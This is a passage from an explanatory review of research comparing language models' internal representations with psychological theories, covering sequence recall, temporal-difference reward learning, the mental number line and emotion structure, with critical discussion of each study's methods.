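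The researchers also tested Llama and Qwen on a task that did require recall. The prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the models had to copy a new list. After recalling one letter, the instruction-trained Llama model went on to the next one 98% of the time. This fell to 28% when the researchers removed 50 of its induction heads, but only to 90% when they removed 50 random heads. Qwen went on to the next letter 0% of the time without the induction heads and 100% without the random heads. When the researchers removed 100 heads, however, both models did badly whether the heads were induction heads or random ones.

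These experiments are good evidence that induction heads help models reproduce a sequence in order. They count against the idea that the models' outputs follow the human recall curve. CMR's equations can still fit the results, because CMR with a drift rate of 1 also recalls words in strict order. But simple copying predicts the same peak without any drifting context.

The difference may arise because human memory is noisy. Ji-An and colleagues cite work showing that, within CMR, a drift rate below 1 is the best policy when memory is noisy. Someone who cannot retrieve "coin" after "river" may still reach "bread" through the lingering context and continue from there. A transformer can attend directly to any word in its prompt, so it may have less need for this fallback.

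### Learning from prediction errors

People and animals also have to learn which actions lead to rewards, even when the reward comes several steps later. In temporal-difference learning, the learner estimates the value Q of each possible action and corrects the estimate after every step:

δ = r + γ × (highest Q available next) − Q

new Q = Q + α × δ

Here r is the immediate reward, α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. The prediction error δ is positive when the outcome is better than expected. Neuroscientists have found in several species that the activity of dopamine neurons resembles this error.

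Consider a game in which the player first chooses left or right, earns nothing, and arrives at either an apple or an orange. A second choice between left and right then earns points. Suppose that α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, that the player values the first move left at 2, and that it leads to the orange, where the best option has a value of 5:

δ = 0 + 0.99 × 5 − 2 = 2.95

new Q = 2 + 0.1 × 2.95 = 2.295

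The value of going left rises even though the player has earned no points, because going left led to a state where the player expects to earn some. If the player then takes the best option at the orange and earns 9 points, the error is 9 − 5 = 4, and the value of that option rises to 5.4. The next time the player goes left, part of this gain is added to the value of going left. A short-sighted learner, with γ set to 0, would never learn anything about the first choice because that choice's immediate reward is always 0.

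In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025, first released in 2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play this game. The prompt listed the model's earlier choices and points, so it could learn without changing its weights. It played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven, and often found the best strategy. A temporal-difference learner predicted its choices significantly better than a short-sighted one did. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama did no better than chance.

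The researchers then looked for δ inside the larger model. Each of its hidden states contains 8,192 numbers, and a single number may contribute to many unrelated concepts. For each of the 80 layers, they therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Hanna and Mueller used on garden-path sentences. It converts a hidden state h into feature strengths, then uses them to build an approximation h′ of the original. Training minimises:

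loss = |h − h′|² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)²

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. In this study, each autoencoder had at most a few dozen active features.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) warn in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that sparse autoencoder features are often noisy or specific to particular tokens. Demircan and colleagues reduced the second problem by always recording the hidden state at the same word, just before the model's choice.

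The feature that best matched δ was in layer 34. Its correlation with δ was 0.58, which means that the two share about a third of their variation. The true relationship may be weaker, since this was the best match among many features. The feature's activation also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards, or where a choice led, partway through a game.

### Removing the error signal

When Demircan and colleagues set this feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned fewer points and its choices looked less like temporal-difference learning. Its choices did not become less like temporal-difference learning when they instead removed the feature in the same layer that correlated least with δ. Multiplying the error feature by −10 weakened the correlations between later layers' features and both δ and the values Q.

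These interventions show that the feature matters for the task, but not necessarily that it works as a prediction error. A feature that encoded how many points the model had just earned would also correlate with δ, and removing it would also harm performance. A more specific test would strengthen the feature after a single outcome. If the feature works as a prediction error, the model should later favour the choice that led to that outcome, while its preferences elsewhere in the game should change much less.

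In a second task, Llama read the moves of a separate program that was learning to reach a goal on a grid, and predicted the next one. It predicted better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when the rewards were random. Four features correlated with δ at 0.75 or higher, and removing them made the predictions much worse, while removing control features had little effect. However, the program used temporal-difference learning. Any features that helped Llama predict its moves might therefore correlate with the program's values, even if Llama learned in some other way.

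One rival hypothesis is that Llama looked up what had happened in the most successful round and predicted the same moves. On a five-by-five grid with a fixed starting point, this look-up rule made nearly the same predictions as Llama. The researchers therefore used a seven-by-seven grid with a random start in each round. The look-up rule's performance fell to about chance, while Llama continued to improve.

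In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk among 15 words arranged in three groups of five and had to predict the next word. Temporal-difference learning can also estimate how often each word is likely to appear in the future, which is called the successor representation. Llama's features correlated more strongly with these estimates (0.62) than with a table of which word follows which (0.49). Removing the feature that best matched δ lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the highest possible average was 25%.

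Most of the analyses gave similar results in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, although neither model played the two-choice game as well as Llama. All three models date from 2024 and are much less capable than the leading systems of late 2026.

### Is it really temporal-difference learning?

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025) showed in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that transformers can learn temporal-difference methods. But transformers can also solve similar problems without these methods. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in new grids and branching mazes using only a record of earlier exploration.

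In the grids, a linear probe could accurately read the value of each location from the hidden states. It was even more accurate when the researchers defined value by the straight-line distance to the goal rather than by the moves the model could make. Further analysis suggested that the model worked out the direction of the goal and moved that way. In the mazes, the probe could recover value only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the model through the whole maze. The model seemed instead to mark which remembered steps lay on the path to the reward and to look up those marks when it had to choose.

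This network was tiny and trained only for navigation, so it may work quite differently from Llama. But the result suggests that Llama's features in the grid task might track distance from the goal rather than value, since value there also depends on that distance. Comparing values with distances, as Fang and Rajan did, could test this.

Attention might also let a model learn from rewards without updating a running estimate. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) gave Qwen3-32B its earlier attempts at a writing task along with their scores. Many attention heads attended more to high-scoring attempts, while others attended more to low-scoring ones. A model could use such heads to imitate its successes and avoid its failures, though the analysis was only correlational.

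In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for prediction errors in a model's reasoning. They estimated the chance of a correct answer after each paragraph of a solution by having the model finish it several times. A paragraph that raised the chance from 0.3 to 0.8 would produce a prediction error of 0.5, ignoring any discount. Probes could predict these errors from a small fraction of the numbers in a hidden state. The researchers called these numbers "dopamine neurons", and called a similar group that predicted whether the model would eventually succeed "value neurons".

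Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. With random neurons set to zero instead, accuracy was 74.6%. Removing value neurons from one of these layers had little effect on the recall of facts. This might be because value neurons are specific to reward, but small disturbances also have more chances to accumulate in a long solution than in a short factual answer.

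Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may simply have unusually large values. The value neurons may also reflect how hard a question looks. In tests on four other models, these neurons predicted success only slightly better on average than question length did, and for the smallest model, question length was the better predictor.

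## Do models represent numbers on a mental number line?

The mental number line is a theory of how people represent quantities. It comes largely from a task in which people see two numbers and say which is larger. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found the distance effect, which is that people answer faster when the numbers are further apart. For example, people compare 1 with 9 faster than 1 with 2. The size effect is that people take longer when the numbers are larger but the difference is the same, so 8 and 9 take longer than 1 and 2. The ratio effect combines these two effects, with people answering faster when the larger number is a bigger multiple of the smaller one.

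The ratio effect resembles Weber's law, a nineteenth-century finding about the senses. According to this law, the smallest difference a person can detect is a fixed share of the starting amount:

smallest detectable difference = k × starting amount

The constant k is called the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can barely tell 10 dots from 12, or 100 dots from 120.

To explain these findings, many psychologists propose that the mind places numbers on a line with logarithmic spacing. On such a line, the distance between two numbers depends only on their ratio:

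| Pair | Difference | Ratio | Distance on a logarithmic line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 8 | 9.000 | 2.197 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2.000 | 0.693 |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.118 |
| 91 and 92 | 1 | 1.011 | 0.011 |
| 91 and 182 | 91 | 2.000 | 0.693 |

On a logarithmic number line, 1 and 2 lie about 63 times as far apart as 91 and 92, because going from 1 to 2 doubles the number, while going from 91 to 92 adds only about 1%. If each number's position is slightly noisy, people will find it hardest to compare numbers that are close together on the line.

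An evenly spaced number line could produce the same behaviour as a logarithmic one if the noise grew in proportion to the number, a pattern psychologists call scalar variability. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't establish that the spacing is logarithmic. In a language model, researchers can measure the spacing directly.

### The three effects in models

In an early test that used only output probabilities, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 yes-or-no questions comparing two things. GPT-3 gave the right answer a higher probability when two numbers, or the sizes of two animals, were further apart. This effect did not appear when the model judged which of two letters comes first in the alphabet, and it was reversed when the model compared months. The reversal may occur because people often write neighbouring months in order.

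In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) looked for the distance, ratio and size effects in the hidden states of four models: BERT, GPT-2, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version of that Qwen model trained further on mathematics. They put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and order, such as "I have a total of 3 apples". They used the similarity between two numbers' hidden states as a stand-in for reaction time, assuming that similar numbers are harder to compare. The distance and ratio effects appeared clearly across these tasks. The size effect was less consistent in the mathematical model, where it appeared for "greater than" sentences but not for "smaller than" ones.

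Hu and colleagues also found that the numbers kept nearly the same arrangement across tasks. After they rotated and rescaled one task's arrangement to match another's, the remaining mismatch averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. Yet the tasks mostly used different directions in the mathematical model's hidden states. The model also represented whether a number was odd or even along its own direction, almost at right angles to the direction for size. They conclude that the tasks share the relations between numbers rather than a fixed location for each number.

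Some of the sentences could produce a distance effect even if the model has no sense of quantity. In "The number after two is three", the hidden state for "three" can carry information about "two", which would make the hidden states for neighbouring numbers more similar. This does not explain the results for the sentence about apples.

The range from 1 to 9 is also too narrow to show much about the shape of the line. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) found that, across all pairs in this range, the difference between two numbers has a correlation of −0.84 with the ratio of the smaller to the larger, so a distance effect can look much like a ratio effect. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) reports the effects in models trained on images, so they are not specific to language.

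### Logarithmic, linear or digit by digit?

Researchers who tested wider ranges reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took numbers close to successive powers of ten and reduced each number's hidden state to a position on a line. They chose the line with two methods. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most, ignoring the numbers' values, while partial least squares uses those values to choose the direction.

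They then calculated an index by dividing the length of each tenfold step by the length of the one before. On an evenly spaced line, the step from 10 to 100 has a length of 90 and the step from 100 to 1,000 has a length of 900, so the index is 10. On a logarithmic line, the steps are equal and the index is 1.

| Model | Index when the method ignores values | Index when the method uses values |
|---|---|---|
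| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With the first method, the spacing was roughly logarithmic or even more compressed, although the numbers were barely in order in Llama-3.1-8B. The spacing was less compressed in every model with the second method.

AlQuabeh and colleagues ran a control with strings of random letters that matched the numbers in length. In Pythia, the strings gave an index of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers, and were nearly as well ordered. A number's length grows roughly with its logarithm, since 10, 100 and 1,000 have two, three and four digits. Pythia's number line could therefore partly reflect length, though a single line captured about twice as much of the variation for numbers as for letter strings.

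*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) is often cited as evidence against a logarithmic number line, but its results are consistent with one. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. Because the numbers covered such a wide range, they trained the probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated very strongly with the true values, so a straight direction in the hidden states tracks the logarithm. The apparent dispute with AlQuabeh and colleagues is therefore mostly about what "linear" means.

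The probes were not precise, however. At every layer, fewer than half of their predictions were within 1% of the true number, which is not accurate enough for exact arithmetic. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models instead represent each digit separately. They trained probes to place each digit on a circle:

digit d → (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

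On this circle, 9 is next to 0. The probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of the numbers left out of their training in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A similar probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

To test whether Llama used these codes, Levy and Geva rotated the code for one digit by half a circle, which should add 5 to the digit modulo 10 and turn 375 into 325. The model then produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Changing the number along a linear direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circular codes therefore affect the output, but because the edits often failed, the model may also use other codes.

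Llama's mistakes also do not fit a number line. When two numbers differed only in the hundreds digit, Llama chose the wrong number 8% of the time, compared with 6% when they differed only in the units digit. On any number line, numbers at least 100 apart should be much easier to compare than numbers less than 10 apart.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that transformers, LSTMs and older word embeddings all represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Treating digits separately may also resemble human thought. Psychologists have found that people partly process tens and units separately when they compare two-digit numbers.

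Models' similarity ratings for numbers also depend on how the numbers are written. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, had six models rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance and with edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other. For example, 100 is as close to 200 as to 101 by edit distance. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%.

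This mixture can cause practical errors. In one question, the researchers asked which of two test tubes, with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. On questions like this, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly chose the number with digits similar to the target's (685 in this example) 37% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

### How can a compressed code allow a linear readout?

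Over a short range, a logarithmic curve is almost straight. The step from 91 to 92 is 0.0109 on the logarithmic line and the step from 99 to 100 is 0.0101, so a linear probe trained on numbers in the nineties would work well.

A linear probe can succeed over a wide range as well, because a hidden state contains thousands of values and the probe can ignore most of them. Suppose that a hidden state has just two values, one logarithmic and one evenly spaced:

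| Number | First value: 10 × log₁₀(number) | Second value: number ÷ 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1.00 |

Suppose a representation encodes each number n as two values, 10 log₁₀ n and n/1,000. The distance from 10 to 100 is then 10.00 and the distance from 100 to 1,000 is 10.04, so the spacing looks logarithmic. But a probe can recover every number exactly by multiplying the second value by 1,000. Overall distances mostly reflect whatever varies most, while a probe can pick out something that varies very little. For the same reason, a hidden state can contain both a logarithmic line and circular digit codes.

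### A test of Weber's law

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered a broader test, with hypotheses about both the spacing of the representations and the models' behaviour. The two main models were instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Cacioli gave them sentences containing 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. At each layer, Cacioli averaged the hidden states for each quantity over five sentences and measured the distance between every pair of averages.

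Cacioli then used representational similarity analysis to compare these distances with an evenly spaced line and a logarithmic one. Logarithmic spacing fitted better in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity and the upper 16 layers, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.96. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic spacing and 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing. Cacioli attributed 55% to 63% of the variation in distances to the logarithm and only 8% to 15% to the number of digits.

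The 96 results are not fully independent, because neighbouring layers of the same model have similar hidden states. As Cacioli acknowledges, other smoothly compressed curves would also give high correlations. The durations and distances were also given in natural units, so short durations included the word "seconds" and long ones included words such as "days". The models could have placed the unit words in order without representing the durations themselves. Equal amounts in different units lay further apart than different amounts in the same unit.

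For the behavioural test, Cacioli asked the models which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times the smaller. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of about 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's estimated Weber fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. A Qwen model that Cacioli added later had an estimated Weber fraction of 0.18, with an even wider confidence interval than Llama's.

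Mistral also scored only 50% when comparing ordinary digits, because it chose answers by their position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the logarithmic spacing but cannot use it to compare numbers. However, the same version of Mistral compared digits with at least 99.9% accuracy in Cacioli's later study of categorical perception, which used a different procedure. The failure therefore probably depends on how the question was asked.

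Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap with questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, yet a linear classifier could read the right answer from their hidden states more than 90% of the time. Two of the models almost always chose the second number. Fine-tuning on the task raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%.

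Both of Cacioli's main models performed at chance on durations and distances. This might mean that logarithmic spacing is not enough to support comparison, but the questions often required converting units, such as comparing one year with 200 days. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if the models treated units separately, but did not run that version.

### Which layers matter for comparison?

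Cacioli also pushed hidden states along the direction that best tracked the logarithm of a number and measured how much the model's answer changed. The planned experiment used digits, which were so easy to compare that the answers had little room to change, and it did not meet its criterion. Cacioli then tried the harder expressions. At layer 5 of Llama, the push changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, 4.1 times as much as pushes in random directions. At layer 23, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, the ratio was only 1.2. The contrast between layers was weaker in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 in an earlier layer and 2.3 in a later one.

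Cacioli interprets this as evidence that the model doesn't use the clearest spacing to compare numbers. The timing of the computation might also explain the result. When Zhu and colleagues replaced hidden states in Mistral during addition, changes at the numbers mattered mainly before layer 14, and changes at the last token mattered mainly after layer 20. If information about the numbers has already moved to later tokens by layer 23 in Llama, changing the hidden states at the numbers in that layer would have little effect, whatever their spacing. The probe may also have found the wrong direction, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 numbers perfectly by chance.

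### Does the spacing come from the text?

Cacioli uses efficient coding to explain why language models would space numbers logarithmically even though they have no senses and no evolved sense of quantity. Efficient coding is the idea that a system with limited capacity should match its code to the inputs it receives. *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007) describes this as a way to use the statistics of the brain's surroundings to predict what the brain computes.

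Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. Suppose that the frequency of a number n is proportional to 1/n, and that a system gives each number space on the line in proportion to its frequency. The first n numbers then take up:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This sum grows almost exactly like the logarithm of n, so the result is a logarithmic line.

Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in a public collection of web text and found that frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/n to predict approximately logarithmic spacing. But under the simple rule above, each tenfold step should be about 1.7 times as long as the one before. The curve that best fitted the models' numbers implies a ratio of only about 1.02, so their spacing is more compressed than this version of the theory predicts. The evidence is also correlational. A stronger test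 would train models on texts with different number frequencies and see whether the spacing changed.

A follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), used the same data to test whether models also have scalar variability. As a substitute for noise, Cacioli measured how much a number's hidden state varied across the five sentences. Under scalar variability, this variation would grow in proportion to the number, giving an exponent of 1. The exponent was instead slightly negative in three models, between −0.03 and −0.05 on average and between −0.09 and −0.21 along the direction for size. Common numbers varied more, perhaps because they appear in more kinds of sentence. Cacioli concludes that text statistics can produce human-like spacing but not human-like noise.

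The difference from people may be smaller than this suggests. On a logarithmic line, constant noise is enough to produce Weber's law, because a given error in position always corresponds to the same percentage error in the number. Noise has to grow with the number only if the line is evenly spaced. For a model with logarithmic spacing, Weber's law therefore predicts an exponent of 0, and the overall results are close to that. A model also produces the same hidden state every time it processes the same sentence, so variation across sentences is not really noise.

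### The gap between 9 and 10

A smooth number line should have no sudden gaps. But people sometimes perceive a smooth range as separate categories, an effect psychologists call categorical perception. For example, when a speech sound changes gradually from "b" to "p", listeners notice a change that crosses the boundary more easily than an equal change within either category.

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for a similar boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers. The study, also preregistered, used six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Cacioli compared a purely logarithmic line with one that added a fixed extra distance between any number below 10 and any number 10 or above. The line with the extra distance fitted better in all six models at every layer in the main analysis. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times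 as long as the average of the other steps.

An extra gap at 15, where the number of digits does not change, made the fit worse in every model. A gap at 100 improved the fit much more than the gap at 10 did, while one at 150 made little difference. Temperatures also showed no extra gap between cold and hot, with the boundary at about 22°C. These results suggest that the effect depends on how numbers are written rather than on categories of meaning. However, "hot" and "cold" have no sharp boundary, and the temperatures ran from −20 to 100, so changes in sign and length elsewhere in the range could have hidden a small effect.

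Tokenization cannot fully explain the gap. Models often split two-digit numbers into more tokens than one-digit numbers, but Llama 3 has a single token each for 9 and 10 and still showed the gap. Since those tokens do not display their digits, Llama 3 must have learned the difference from how people use the numbers in text.

In another control, Cacioli gave the models invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket" in a stated order. An arbitrary boundary in the middle of the list produced only a very small gap.

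Cacioli regards the gap at 10 as a real form of categorical perception that comes from the input's format and requires no explicit knowledge of the category. All six models had the gap, but only the Gemma and Qwen models could reliably say whether a number had one digit or two, and even Qwen put the boundary slightly too high. On this view, the models show that a written format can be enough to create category boundaries, an idea psychologists have proposed but found hard to test in people.

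A simpler reading is that the hidden states record only how many digits a number has. In the speech example, the sound changes smoothly and the listener adds the boundary, whereas the boundary between 9 and 10 is already in the input. A model that represents this boundary accurately is not distorting the input.

The behavioural results do not rule this out. In five of the six models, the logits of the two answers were further apart when the numbers were on opposite sides of 10, even for pairs with the same ratio. But any two-digit number is larger than any one-digit number, so a model could use length to compare them. Cacioli also changed Llama's confidence by shifting its early hidden states along the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. That direction also separates small numbers from large ones, so the shift could have changed the model's representation of size rather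 than category.

Repeating the experiment with the words "nine" and "ten" would help identify the cause of the gap, because the words have no digits to count. If the gap disappeared, the numerals probably caused it. If it remained, the models' representations of the numbers themselves would seem to include the boundary between one and two digits.

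## Are emotions arranged inside models as psychological theories say?

Psychologists have proposed more than one arrangement of emotions, whereas numbers have an agreed order, so researchers know roughly what a number line inside a model should look like. In James Russell's 1980 circumplex, emotions lie around a circle whose two axes are valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to intense. Excitement is pleasant and intense, contentment is pleasant and calm, and fear is unpleasant and intense.

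Appraisal theory holds that an emotion follows from how a person judges, or appraises, an event, including whether it was pleasant, who caused it and whether it was predictable. If someone breaks a flatmate's vase, the flatmate may feel angry and the person who broke it may feel guilty, because they judge the same event differently.

The circumplex and appraisal theory both include pleasantness, so a test of pleasantness alone cannot tell them apart. They differ more clearly over pairs such as anger and fear. The circumplex puts these two emotions close together because both are unpleasant and intense, whereas appraisal theory can separate them by whether the person blames someone else.

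### Pleasantness and intensity in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for this structure in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had access to the model's hidden states because they work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. In each story a character felt the emotion, but the text never named it.

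The researchers then averaged the hidden states for each emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear:

emotion vector = average for this emotion − average for all emotions

They also removed the main directions in which hidden states varied across emotionally neutral dialogues, since these were unlikely to concern emotion.

Principal component analysis of the emotion vectors gave a result much like the circumplex. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation among the vectors and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The second accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. These correlations cover the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier study of people.

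The evidence for arousal is weaker. With only 45 emotions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.66 runs from about 0.45 to 0.80, and in some layers arousal was spread over the second and third components. The first two components leave 59% of the variation unexplained, which could include many distinctions that the circumplex omits. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the arrangement surprising, because simple word embeddings might show it too. They treat it as a check that the vectors capture something meaningful about emotion.

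Other tests suggest that the vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol. The versions differ by one digit, but the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers for the dangerous dose.

### Do open models have the same arrangement?

Researchers outside Anthropic have tried to replicate the result on open models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no training as an assistant, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new stories to the same design. The first component correlated with pleasantness at 0.72, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.67. The arrangement therefore does not depend on training a model to be an assistant.

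Gemma's arousal correlation was slightly higher than Claude's, but Hollowell does not count it as a replication because it appeared only in later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. Claude also wrote the stories, so the result concerns how Gemma represents emotions as Claude writes about them.

The choice of writer can matter a great deal. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on stories that each of them had written. The table shows the highest correlation at any layer:

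| Model tested | Writer of the stories | Pleasantness | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Both models had a much clearer arousal axis when they read Gemma's stories, perhaps because those stories varied more in intensity. Each emotion had only nine stories, and taking the best of 30 or 40 layers somewhat inflates all the correlations.

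The two models also differed in where the pleasantness axis appeared. In Apertus, the first component barely correlated with pleasantness until halfway through the layers. In Gemma, the correlation peaked in the first half and then fell sharply. The arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors changed little at that point, so the model probably still represented pleasantness, but no longer as the largest source of variation. The pleasantness axis is thus fairly consistent across models, though its depth varies, and the findings on arousal depend heavily on the materials.

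### From a situation to an emotion

Appraisal theory makes predictions about situations, so it needs different data. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used 6,800 short descriptions of real events. Their writers described events that had made them feel a particular emotion, from a list of 13 labels, and rated each event on 23 appraisals. The writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" felt pride and rated the event 5 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other people's agency (how far someone else caused it). The writer of "A housemate came at me with a knife" felt fear and gave the opposite ratings.

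The researchers asked ten open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to name each writer's emotion, and compared the logits of the 13 labels. The models chose the writer's own label at least about 40% of the time, while human readers choose it about 50% of the time.

Linear probes for emotion became more accurate up to around the middle layers, then improved little. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, accuracy peaked at layer 10. The researchers also patched the attention output from a description of one emotion into the model's processing of a description of another. This transferred the first emotion to the answer mainly when they patched the middle layers (9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B). As a control, they kept the prompt format but asked for the first word of each description. The final layers then mattered most, so the format alone does not explain the importance of the middle layers.

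Tak and colleagues analysed only the descriptions on which the model and the writer agreed, at least 2,700 for each model. This makes sense for studying how a model reaches a correct answer, but it can exclude up to 60% of the data, and the remaining descriptions are probably the most clear-cut. The labels used to train the probes also always matched the answer the model was about to give. The probes may therefore locate where the model computes its answer rather than where it represents the writer's emotion.

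The excluded descriptions could have provided a strong test of appraisal theory, because the theory predicts which wrong emotion a model should name if it misjudges who was to blame for an event.

### Steering appraisals

To test whether appraisals affect the answer, Tak and colleagues trained a separate probe to predict each appraisal rating in Llama 3.2 1B. The probe's weights give a direction in the hidden states. Appraisals tend to go together, so the researchers removed whatever part of each direction the other appraisals' directions could account for. They then added the remaining direction, z, to the hidden state:

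new hidden state = hidden state + β × z / |z|

The number β sets the strength of the push, and a minus sign in place of the plus weakens the appraisal. At layer 9, the model's answers changed largely as the theory predicts:

| Change to the appraisals | Emotions the model named more often |
|---|---|
| More pleasantness | Joy and pride |
| Less pleasantness | Sadness, guilt and anger |
| More agency of others | Anger |
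| Less agency of others | Guilt |
| More pleasantness and less agency of others | Pride, with no joy |

The agency results are the most informative, because agency is not an axis of the circumplex. However, the same changes gave implausible results in early layers and had little effect in the last ones.

A simpler explanation is that the probe could be predicting other people's agency from "anger" in the hidden state. Writers who felt angry usually rated other people's agency highly, and by layer 9 the hidden state may already contain much of the model's answer. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction would then make the model name anger more often without making it represent anyone else as responsible. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only correlate with the emotions, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals. Researchers could train the agency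 probe on descriptions of a single emotion, or check whether steering also changes the model's answer about who caused the event.

### Do changed appraisals change predictions?

Another approach is to change the appraisal in the text and see whether the model's prediction changes accordingly. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 accounts of recent events, each with the writer's explanation of how they judged the event, 22 appraisal ratings and the emotions they felt. For 500 of the accounts, five other people also gave their own interpretations.

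The researchers picked cases in which a writer and a reader had given opposite ratings on an appraisal. They kept the story but replaced the writer's explanation with the reader's, then checked whether the models' predictions moved in the same direction as the human ratings. The experiment examined only the models' answers.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5-9B adjusted their predicted appraisals as expected on most dimensions. Llama 3.1-8B and PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling dialogues, responded more weakly, but they identified negative emotions slightly better than human readers did, scoring 0.60 and 0.59 against 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A model can therefore name emotions well while making little use of the appraisals it reads. Tak and colleagues kept the descriptions that a model had labelled correctly, which calls for caution because a correct label need not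 come from appraisals.

The swap changes more than the appraisal, because people's explanations often contain emotional language. One reader wrote that a cancelled family holiday mattered because it was "a massive disappointment", and a model could respond to that phrase alone. For emotion labels, the strongest effects also came from how much the event mattered and whether it suited the person's goals. Suiting someone's goals is close to being pleasant, so that effect does little to separate appraisal theory from the circumplex.

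Models also gained little from producing their own appraisals. When Sun and colleagues gave each model an explanation it had written, the score for negative emotions fell by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 and 0.06 for Claude. One reason may be that the models tended to exaggerate the emotions in their explanations.

### Jealousy and a placebo

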